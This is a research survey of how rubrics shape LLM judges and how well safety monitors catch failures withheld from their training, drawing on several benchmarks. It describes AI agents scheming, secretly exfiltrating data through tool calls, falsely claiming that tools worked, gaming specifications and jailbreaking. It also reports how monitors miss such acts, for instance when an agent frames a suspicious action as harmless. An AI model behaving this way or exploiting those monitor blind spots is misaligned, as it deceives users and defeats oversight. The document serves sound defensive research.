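Farrow and colleagues also tested the effect of removing criteria from a list, using 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers and a rubric in which 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. On the hardest errors, the correct answer scored higher with the full rubric 79% of the time, again counting ties as half. Without the criteria about facts, that figure fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%. The remaining criteria, on matters such as relevance and completeness, did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

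A general criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" covers any wrong fact, but the grader still has to find the error from its own knowledge, as it does with a plain request. On the medical benchmarks, such criteria separated original from faulty answers only 54% of the time, against 61% for criteria written for each question.

The same gap appears in other fields. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* notes that a rubric for code can omit a requirement, in which case a program loses no marks for violating it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which studies rubrics for legal work, starts from a large pool of possible criteria and concludes that choosing which ones to keep is harder than thinking of them. If so, some errors go unlisted even though the rubric's author had considered them.

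Some errors can't be listed in advance. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes earlier work on "criteria drift", in which people change their criteria as they grade, and some criteria make sense only after they have seen particular outputs. A rubric written before anyone sees the outputs will lack those criteria.

Removing the list altogether can also lead judges to miss errors. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave judges a set of reports, some of which left out a finding they should have included, and asked for an overall verdict without any criteria. Claude Sonnet passed all the incomplete reports, Haiku passed 83% and Opus 75%. The paper attributes this to the judges not being asked to check for completeness. A list may therefore add checks that a judge wouldn't otherwise make.

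Judges also don't keep strictly to their lists. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases in which a judge overlooked an explicit requirement and others in which it added one. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not calling a safeguard "necessary", which the rubric hadn't asked for. A judge that adds requirements may catch some unlisted errors, but an operator can't rely on it to do so, and it also raises false alarms.

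### Faults that a narrow request keeps out of the report

A model may also leave out a fault that it can describe when the request is broader. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each mentions both a lung nodule (a small spot that may need follow-up) and an immediately dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung. Four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings. When the request was for "a detailed work-up of the nodule", GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

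When Shin also told the models to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, none of them ever reported the danger, but they were obeying an explicit ban. The request for a work-up is more informative because it contains no ban, and a doctor who made it would certainly want to know about a collapsed lung.

These models were writing reports, not criticising anyone's work, but a critic with a short list is in a similar position. Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule and found that longer lists did not do more harm, which counts against the idea that lists narrow attention by giving a model more to do. With one question, the models hardly ever mentioned the danger. With three, Haiku mentioned it in 88% of cases, while the two OpenAI models still never did. The average answer grew from 189 to 1,046 characters, so a likelier explanation is that a narrow question leads to a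 short answer with no room for anything else, though only some models use the extra room when they get it.

Stronger models don't reliably avoid the problem. In usable answers on a smaller set of 24 descriptions, GPT-5 never reported the danger under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it 83–96% of the time, even though one of the instructions told it not to. The descriptions all follow a few templates and language models graded the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to real scans. But the differences between models are too large to dismiss, and an operator can test a critic by giving it the same work with a broad and a narrow prompt.

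### Length, order and separate passes

When work has to pass every item on a checklist, a longer list covers more kinds of error but also raises the false alarm rate, even if the critic applies each item as carefully as before. Suppose each check wrongly fails a sound report 5% of the time, independently of the others. About 81% of sound reports (0.95⁴) would pass four checks, but only 54% would pass twelve.

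*Rubrics Carry the Standard* reports a more extreme case. Checklists written by people passed 96–100% of the correct reports, whichever model was the judge. A checklist generated by a language model passed 21% of them with its first four checks, 2% with eight and 4% with twelve. Most of these rejections came from the content of the checks. Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something the report wasn't supposed to contain, such as advice to disable anonymous access. Extending a list automatically is therefore risky unless someone tests the new items on correct work.

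In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that when a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, changing their order also changes the scores. They also found that judges favour score options in certain positions, and that averaging over a few random orders of the options reduces the resulting error for most models. Averaging improved agreement with human scores mainly for judges with a strong bias.

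Asking about each criterion in a separate request removes the influence of order. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main experiments. It cites the "halo effect", in which a person who likes one quality of a thing rates its other qualities more highly, and work showing related effects in language models. A model that judges every criterion in a single request might rate the arithmetic too highly because the explanation is clear. Separate verdicts also produced most of the improvement in the clinical-note experiment by Fox and colleagues.

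Splitting a vague overall score into yes-or-no questions makes judges more consistent. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), CheckEval, a method that does this, raised average agreement between twelve judge models by 0.45. But two judges with the same checklist will both ignore whatever it leaves out, so their agreement is not evidence that the checklist covers all the errors.

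Asking about each listed item in a separate request keeps the items from interfering with one another. It does not help the judge catch unlisted errors, and may make it less likely to report them, because a judge that reads the whole work to answer one narrow question has no reason to mention anything else. None of these studies compares separate and combined requests on errors that no criterion names.

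### Human reviewers with and without lists

Software engineers tested checklists on people long before language models existed. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students looked for faults in documents that specify what a program should do. Some used no particular method, others used a general checklist, and a third group used "scenarios", in which each member of a three-person team followed a detailed procedure for finding one class of fault.

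Reviewers with a checklist did no better than reviewers without a method. Reviewers with scenarios found more of the faults their procedures targeted, and were not measurably worse than the others at finding other faults. This result should be treated with caution, because *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) repeated the experiment with the original materials and only partly reproduced its findings.

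The best-known evidence on the other side comes from a study of radiologists. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in a series of scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists didn't see it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it.

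A gorilla is not a medical finding, and radiologists might miss one even in a broad search. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues later addressed both objections by using a real abnormality and a comparison group. Their last scan contained a nine-centimetre breast tumour, which 66% of the radiologists searching for lung nodules missed. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched the same kind of scan for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the tumour. More experienced radiologists were no less likely to miss it.

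The two lines of research may differ because of how people search. Following a procedure through a requirements document requires understanding sentences that may contain other faults. Someone looking for small round spots can pass over a large mass without considering what it is. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, also warn that many medical studies of missed findings don't clearly show that narrow attention was the cause. Language models don't search a page with their eyes, so the human results can suggest experiments on critics but can't substitute for those experiments.

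### Prompt designs that limit the loss

The evidence that a list makes critics miss unlisted errors is strongest where the request or the output format has no room for those errors. It is weak where the list merely accompanies a general request to find faults, since the COBOL study lacks its crucial comparison and the FBI results have other explanations. An operator can guard against the problem in either case by having the critic review the work with a general prompt first, then giving it the checklist or another tool's findings in a fresh request. That way, the hints can't influence the first review. An ordinary program then combines the results, so no finding is lost because a judge leaves it out.

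The open review can also follow a narrow one, as a check on it. GPT-4o mini wrote 24 nodule reports that all omitted the dangerous finding, and Shin gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the original scan descriptions. The prompt asked for any critical finding missing from the report, without naming one, and Sonnet found all 24. On 24 scans with no such finding, it raised three false alerts. At the same rates, 1,000 reports with 10 omissions would produce about 124 false alerts and 10 correct ones. The omissions were also easy to see for anyone who looked, so a subtler fault would be a harder test. Hults and colleagues similarly suggest that in hospitals, a second reviewer with different expectations or goals might notice what the first had no reason to look for.

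Adding error types to the rubric helps the grader detect those types. When Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 types into criteria, the grader detected 91% of invented evidence, 86% of needless referrals to emergency care and 62% of wrong treatments. But it often flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended. It also had an advantage, because its criteria listed exactly the kinds of error the researchers had planted.

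Checking every factual claim doesn't require a list of named errors. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs in which the faulty answer had scored the same as the original under the rubric. They had a model split each answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, and flag those that the evidence didn't support. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of the faulty answers. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but some of those objections may have been correct, because nobody had verified the originals. The 380 pairs included no omissions, which this method would have trouble finding because when a warning is missing, there is no claim to look up.

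## How monitors do on kinds of failure withheld from them

A checklist cannot include a kind of error that nobody has seen before, so a monitor has to recognise it using other information. Researchers have trouble measuring how well monitors do this because whoever writes a test case already knows what failure it contains.

Automatically generated tests can still leave out the failures a monitor misses. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate records of AI agents secretly pursuing harmful goals, and other models to filter out the unconvincing ones. They point out that a filter looking for the same things as the monitor is likely to share its blind spots. The filter would then discard the cases it failed to recognise, leaving the test without cases that the monitor also misses. They avoided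 this by telling the filter which attack each record was supposed to contain, which they knew only because their own system had planned the attack.

Guard models classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and companies train them on large collections of labelled examples. This makes it hard to test existing ones on a held-out failure type, the usual substitute. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that researchers would first have to find several failures missing from those collections, and that developers would probably train the next generation of models on them. The team therefore built its own guard models from a deliberately narrow collection.

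A monitor's hit rate on a withheld type of failure could be higher or lower than its hit rate on failures no one has imagined. The language model underneath the monitor has probably read about the withheld failure, which makes the test too easy. The researchers could also describe that failure clearly enough to collect hundreds of examples, whereas people might not recognise an unanticipated failure even while looking at it. However, a company's own monitor has seen many more kinds of failure than the narrow training sets in these tests contain, so the test may be too harsh on monitors in use.

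### Seven withheld failures

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"). To make the training set, they took users' messages from a public collection and had a language model answer them with a specified degree of harmful intent. Another model scored how harmful each answer actually was, and they used the scores to label the conversations safe or unsafe. They then used the resulting 85,164 conversations to train guard models from six open language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

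A guard model gives each conversation x a score S(x), which is higher the more likely the conversation is to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues set the threshold t so that only 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind score above it:

- P(S(x) > t) = 0.01 for familiar safe conversations
- hit rate = P(S(x) > t) for the conversations of one failure type

The threshold was set using 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so it depends on roughly the 22 that look most suspicious. The table gives the hit rates for two monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One is the guard model, and the other had no safety training and followed a written constitution instead.

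| Conversations | What the assistant does | Guard model | Model with a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | Gives harmful answers like those in the training set | 90.8% | 50.1% |
| Controlling | Steers users towards actions that harm them | 82.7% | 13.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by a cipher or a story | 46.3% | 33.2% |
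| Scheming | Writes down a hidden harmful aim, then acts on it | 37.1% | 10.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses a tool, for example to send data elsewhere | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | Writes a program with a security hole | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Mean of the seven withheld types | | 31.3% | 13.6% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard model and 18.2% for the model with a constitution, but those averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. On the withheld types alone, the guard model caught 31.3%, about a third of its hit rate on familiar types.

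Some of the failures that the Gemma guard model missed are not subtle. In one conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says it has created the playlist. In another, the assistant writes a web program that pastes text from the address bar straight into a database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. This security hole is among the best known, and Gemma's training data must have included many warnings about it. Even so, all six guard models had a hit rate of 0.0% on insecure code. In the scheming conversations, the assistant states or implies its hidden aim in writing, but the Gemma guard model passed 63% of them.

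Controlling behaviour, the type of failure the guard model caught best, may not have been fully withheld. Feng and colleagues had a language model search the training data for each withheld type, and it matched 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations to the description of controlling behaviour, compared with 0.3% to 2.9% for the other types. They attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the searching model. But one of their examples of a controlling answer advises a shopper without a receipt to exaggerate and make a scene, which is close to the ordinary harmful advice that fills the training set. The 82.7% hit rate on controlling behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well the guard model would catch a truly new failure.

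The lowest hit rates are also confounded by unfamiliar requests. The guard model caught an average of 57% of the failures in the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets, where users' messages resemble those in the training data and only the assistant's answers are new. It caught an average of 12% in the other four sets, where the requests are unfamiliar too because they involve code, tools or a cipher. The test includes no secure code or honest tool use, so it can't show whether the guard model failed to tell insecure code from secure code or treated all code as harmless.

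### A general constitution as the only guide

The second monitor in the table tests whether a broad standard can replace examples. Feng and colleagues trained the six open models to follow instructions in general, without any data made for safety training. They then gave each model a constitution and asked it to score conversations from 0 (extreme violation) to 100 (full compliance). The paper doesn't include the constitution, so readers can't judge how broad it was.

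With Gemma 2 9B, this monitor did much worse than the guard model on most types. With each of the other five models, it caught 0.0% of every type, including the familiar unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues explain that the model sometimes gave safe conversations low scores, which forced them to set a very strict threshold.

A crude scoring scale can reduce a monitor's hit rate to zero. Suppose a monitor gives the worst possible mark to 30 of the 2,160 safe conversations. Flagging only the conversations with that mark would produce a false alarm rate of 1.4%, over the 1% limit, so the monitor would have to flag nothing, even if it also gave the worst mark to every unsafe conversation. The zeros may reflect this crudeness more than an inability to apply the constitution. When Feng and colleagues relaxed the limit from 0.5% to 2%, the average hit rate for the Gemma version rose from 8.0%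 to 21.9%.

The constitution did help with hidden tool calls, where the monitor caught 14.7% compared with the guard model's 2.8%. This suggests that a broad standard can cover some failures that labelled examples leave out. But there was no honest tool use for comparison, so the monitor might only have been flagging tool use in general.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A monitor can check whether a conversation resembles anything in the training data, instead of whether it is unsafe. This doesn't require anyone to name a failure, which makes it attractive for catching failures that nobody has thought of. Feng and colleagues tested several such detectors, and two worked best.

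One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers trained a model to predict the safe conversations in the training set, word by word (strictly, piece by piece, since models split some words). For a text of n words, the standard formula is:

- perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word, given the words before it. If it gave every word a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. If 5 words in a text of 200 instead had a probability of 1/1,000 each, the perplexity would rise only to about 4.6, because the other 195 words dilute their effect. Perplexity detects sycophantic answers fairly well because they contain surprising flattery throughout, but it is poor at detecting a false claim that a tool worked, which may take only a few ordinary words.

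The other detector uses the guard model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads. Feng and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each safe training conversation and calculated their mean μ and their covariance matrix C, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a new conversation with activations h, the Mahalanobis distance is:

- D = √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ))

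The matrix C⁻¹ adjusts for normal variation. If one activation usually varies by about 10 and another, independently, by about 1, a deviation of 5 adds little to the distance for the first and a lot for the second.

The combined monitor adds the two kinds of score: S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_unfamiliar(x). Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight λ that didn't lower the hit rate on familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned it on the withheld types. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

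| Type | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
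| Mean | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both detectors to the guard model raised the average detection rate reported by Feng and colleagues from 38.8% to 45.7%. Nearly all of the improvement was on types of failure that the guard model already caught fairly often, and the rates for the three types it almost always missed stayed below 3%. Doubling the false alarms permitted on familiar safe conversations, from 1% to 2%, helped the guard model about as much without the detectors, raising its average to 44.1%.

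Detectors look better when the alternative is a bigger model. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors caught slightly more than one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors, 36.7% against 36.0% on the reported average. Using the smaller model would save considerable money for an operator who pays for every conversation a monitor reads.

The monitor with Mahalanobis distance also flags harmless conversations when they are unfamiliar, as the last row of the table shows. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Its limit of 1% false alarms applied only to familiar conversations, and the new language made these unfamiliar. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data, it flagged only 7.6%, and its average hit rate stayed the same.

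This makes the false alarms manageable in a service where people review what the monitor flags and add the harmless cases, provided they can recognise which cases are harmless. The test has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't show whether a detector that has become used to the language would miss them. The detector also can't help with a failure that looks ordinary. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, the sycophantic and controlling conversations lay close to the familiar ones, and the Mahalanobis distance improved detection of them the least.

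### Training on more kinds of failure

Developers could respond to these results by training monitors on more kinds of failure, in the hope that the monitors learn what the failures have in common. A simple test would add some withheld types to the training set and see whether detection of the others improves. The result could be hard to interpret because some types resemble each other. When Feng and colleagues trained the Gemma guard model on hidden tool calls, its hit rate on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%, but both types involve an assistant deceiving its user about tools.

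They therefore compared two arrangements for each withheld type of failure. In the first, they trained six guard models, each on one of the six other types, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the models flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard model on all six. Both arrangements benefit from resemblances between types, so a higher hit rate for the single model would suggest that variety itself helps.

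| Withheld type | Original training | Any of six models | One model trained on six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Varied training clearly helped with scheming for all six base models. Its effect on hidden tool calls was less consistent. The single model trained on six types did better than the six separate models with Gemma 2 9B and worse with the largest Qwen model. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training alone. Their advice is sound for insecure code, where no single model trained on six types caught more than about 10%.

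However, the comparison probably understates the value of variety. Each of the six guard models is allowed to raise false alarms on 1% of safe conversations, so the group can raise them on up to 6% if the alarms fall on different conversations, while the single model is limited to 1%. Whatever the cause, training on six more types raised the mean hit rate on the withheld type from 31% to 52%, a larger gain than the detectors of unfamiliar input gave.

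Other held-out tests are more encouraging. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) withholds four risk topics from a small guard model's training and reports that the model still recognises harmful requests on those topics. *PolicyMem* (2026) withholds one organisation's or dataset's entire scheme for classifying unsafe content, and the chance that its system ranks an unsafe case above a safe one falls only from 95.8% to 93.0%.

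The kind of failure withheld explains much of the difference. A harmful request on a new topic is still harmful, and separate taxonomies of unsafe content are likely to overlap on subjects such as violence. But a false report that a tool worked contains nothing harmful on its face, so a monitor that has learned to spot dangerous content is unlikely to flag it. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar limit. Adding written safety policies to a small guard model's training raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test from the same source as the policies, but barely changed its scores on two other tests.

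### Training on known misbehaviour and testing on loopholes

Unlike MOOD, Yang and colleagues' AutoMonitor-Bench pairs each example of misbehaviour with a benign response to the same request, so it measures false alarms on the same kind of work. Its 3,010 items cover safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming (exploiting loopholes).

Yang and colleagues added temptations to ordinary tasks to elicit gaming. One request mentions that the system will accept whatever the model reports about whether its tests passed. A response counted as gaming only if two reviewers agreed that it pursued apparent success at the expense of the real task.

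The monitors were 22 models, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Under the basic prompt, each had to carry out a "safety and integrity audit" and give a verdict of true or false, without being told what kinds of misbehaviour to look for. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the least but raised more false alarms than average.

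A second prompt required monitors to quote evidence of any misbehaviour and say how severe it was. Yang and colleagues published detailed figures for four models. These are the ones for specification gaming, with d′ (sensitivity) calculated from their error rates:

| Monitor | Miss rate, basic → evidence | False alarm rate, basic → evidence | d′, basic → evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18% → 5% | 50% → 68% | 0.9 → 1.2 |
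| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% → 3% | 65% → 74% | 0.9 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% → 5% | 55% → 75% | 0.7 → 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38% → 22% | 47% → 48% | 0.4 → 0.8 |

The evidence prompt told monitors to be conservative and not to speculate, but three of the four objected much more often than under the basic prompt, to gaming and honest work alike. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mainly moves a monitor along the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Sensitivity to gaming also seems to rise modestly in all four models. The demand for evidence may not be the reason, because the evidence prompt, unlike the basic one, gives "Gaming" as an example of a category the monitor might report. The experiment can't separate the effect of that hint from the effect of asking for evidence.

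Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. They report that about 28% of its training examples were safety violations and about 72% were sycophancy and bias, which confirms that it was not trained on specification gaming.

Training on unsafe code worked perfectly on more unsafe code, where the miss rate fell from 59% to 0% and the false alarm rate from 29% to 3%. On specification gaming in code, the miss rate rose from 49% to 86%. The false alarm rates for the same items change how this result looks:

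| Training of Qwen3-4B | Miss rate on gaming in code | False alarm rate | d′ | c (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 35% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe code | 86% | 6% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 7% | 89% | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| All the training data | 70% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The monitor trained on unsafe code was poor at telling gaming from honest work before that training. It got no worse at this afterward, but it flagged work far less often. The monitor trained on sycophancy missed only 7% of the gaming, but it also flagged nearly all the honest work and could barely tell the two apart.

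Yang and colleagues report that training on the full set failed to generalise to gaming, because the miss rate rose from 49% to 70%. But the monitor's sensitivity (d′) improved from 0.4 to 1.0. With only 298 items of this type, that rise is about twice its standard error, so it could be partly luck. When they repeated the training with a model of 8 billion parameters, the miss rate rose from 43% to 78% and the false alarm rate fell from 47% to under 1%, which again implies higher sensitivity. Training on known misbehaviour may therefore teach a monitor something useful about loopholes but also set its threshold too high to make use of it.

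An operator can't easily correct this, because choosing a better threshold for gaming requires examples of gaming, and nobody has examples of an unanticipated failure. If operators choose the threshold using familiar misbehaviour, as they normally would, a monitor like this one looks nearly perfect but misses most of the new failures.

### Broad standards for stronger models

The monitors that Feng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained are all small by current standards. A more capable model might not need examples of a failure if its instructions state a broad enough principle. Researchers at Anthropic studied a related question in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) by training chatbots on either one general principle or a list of specific ones. That work concerned the chatbots' own behavior, and the models are long outdated.

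The results for untrained models on AutoMonitor-Bench only partly support this idea. With a prompt that named no kind of misbehaviour, DeepSeek-V3 caught 90% of the specification gaming but also flagged 65% of the honest responses. Honest and dishonest responses answer the same request, so monitors may have reacted to the temptation in the request rather than to the response.

Storf and colleagues used stronger monitors (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). They started with a single broad definition of scheming, roughly that an AI deceives people about what it is doing while it pursues goals they wouldn't want. Language models used this definition to invent 2,000 records of agents at work, half of them benign. The researchers used these records to choose among 15 monitoring prompts, then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 records of agents working in real software environments.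 In one task, an agent asked to set up cloud storage also had a secret instruction to create a hidden administrator account.

Each monitor saw the agent's actions but not its private reasoning, and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The measure is the average hit rate across false alarm rates from 0% to 20%, so a perfect monitor would score 1.0 and random guessing would score 0.1. The best monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866. A frontier model with a broad definition can therefore do well in settings that were not used to choose its prompt.

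Storf and colleagues withheld the setting, though, not the kind of failure. They checked by hand that every secret task in the test fell under the definition, and they chose flagrant ones. They also left out the roughly 49% of attempts in which the agent didn't complete its secret task, because they couldn't tell whether it had tried. The monitors still missed some recognisable patterns. Some agents openly mentioned a suspicious action but described it as harmless, and others gave a plausible technical reason for it or presented it as extra help.

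Attempts to fix such misses one by one had limited success. Storf and colleagues studied the records that a monitor had misjudged, added instructions aimed at those mistakes, and kept the version that scored best. This helped when they started from a bare prompt, but usually not when they started from the best of the 15 prompts. Manual editing did bring a significant improvement with one of the two sets of invented records. After three rounds, each correction caused new errors elsewhere. They suggest that an instruction meant for one kind of failure changes how a monitor treats everything else, much as a hint about one error can make a critic object more readily in general. Using 1,000 records from the real software environments to choose a prompt gave a score of 0.81, no better than using invented records, so unfamiliar settings were probably not the main obstacle.

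Some of the most recent results for frontier monitors come from tests in which the monitor is told what kind of failure to look for. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its ratings and the reference ratings. Each model received a scoring guide for the kind of failure in question, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, so the results don't show whether it would have noticed the failure under a general instruction.

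Apollo Research found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between models' errors was up to 0.78 for two Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging the ratings of models from different companies worked better than asking one model repeatedly. A second monitor from another company might catch some failures that the first one misses because it wasn't told to look for them, but Apollo Research didn't test this.

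Some guard models accept new rules while in use, which places them between models that check a fixed list and models that apply a general principle. *SingGuard* (2026) starts with more than 80 types of risk, and an operator can narrow, expand or replace them without retraining the model. The model has to base each decision on the rules in force at the time. Being able to change the rules this way shortens the delay between discovering a failure and checking for it, but somebody still has to discover the failure, perhaps from users' complaints, and write the rule.

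A general instruction also has to define failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a prompt that lists no failure types. The judge's task is to find concrete incidents in which an agent plausibly made a session less successful. To limit false alarms, the prompt includes instructions not to force failures and to compare the work with what the user asked for. This standard can cover mistakes that no list contains, as long as they visibly harm the task. An agent that did everything its user asked but also quietly copied the user's files elsewhere might pass, because the session would look like a success.

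## How to look for failures without saying what they are

A failure that nobody has named can still have visible effects. Users may become annoyed, or one model may start doing something that other models don't. An operator can search for these effects, then have a person or a language model work out what went wrong.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses the moods of ChatGPT's users to find failures it has not specified in advance. Language model judges search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quote their evidence. Models then group the diagnoses to show which problems recur.

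In one of these conversations, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and described a different earthquake. When the user questioned this several times, ChatGPT repeated its answer and claimed there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan gives no absolute rates, but if, for example, the mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, then 98% of the conversations selected by mood would contain no violation. The search would also miss about 90% of all violations.

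A user's worsening mood is therefore a weak hint about which conversations to read, and roughly which part, but it doesn't indicate what kind of error to look for. Users can also become upset for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the judges still have to decide whether anything went wrong.

### Whether the judges work without being told

Users' messages often pointed the judges to the failures, although Sheahan concludes that the judges can diagnose failures "without being told what pathologies to look for". In five of the seven published examples, the user complained about ChatGPT's behaviour or reported that its answer hadn't worked. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The user ran it and reported losing everything. A judge that reads this report has something close to a true hint, and Sheahan acknowledges that the failure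 would be hard to detect without it.

The users in the other two examples were upset but didn't blame ChatGPT. One wanted help making a girl cry, and the other wanted to rewrite messages begging someone for a gift card. The judges read the begging as a sign of the user's distress, and only then noticed that ChatGPT might be helping with a scam. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

A fairer test would have the judges assess the same conversations without the users' reactions. Findings by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the judges would do worse. In real conversations where Gemini 3 Flash needed the user's complaint to fix a problem, a judge that didn't see the complaint preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time. However, the labels for these conversations were unreliable.

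Most of the seven examples also broke rules that OpenAI had already written. Five violated the Model Spec, one was a borderline violation, and the gift-card case came under a separate policy on misuse. But some of these rules are very broad. The instruction to consider uncertainty covers both the earthquake and the macro, and could have been written without either case in mind. In the borderline case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, and the closest rule only discourages uninformative or redundant text. The examples are good evidence that judges can find specific failures that a broad rule doesn't name, but much weaker evidence that they can find failures that no rule covers.

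OpenAI also tested the judges on real conversations and on ones where people had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. GPT-5 detected problems better than o3, and o3 better than o1, mainly because the stronger models missed fewer. GPT-5's severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, were closest to those of human experts. But like any labelled test, this one contained only failures that somebody had recognised. Bad conversations also made up a larger share of the test than of ordinary traffic, so the judges' precision would be lower in normal use.

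As a further check, the judges compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. They found, for instance, that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. These findings matched OpenAI's release notes and complaints on social media, so the method evidently picks up real differences, though people had already noticed these ones.

### Failures that users don't react to

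Users don't complain about many failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, and many left.

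The 79% figure overstates the difficulty for OpenAI's method, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could show a reaction. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible. Judges that look for changes in mood may also detect subtler signs than the overt ones Potts and Sudhof counted.

On a sample of the same requests, newer models reduced the failure rate from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because every conversation in the sample had only one user message.

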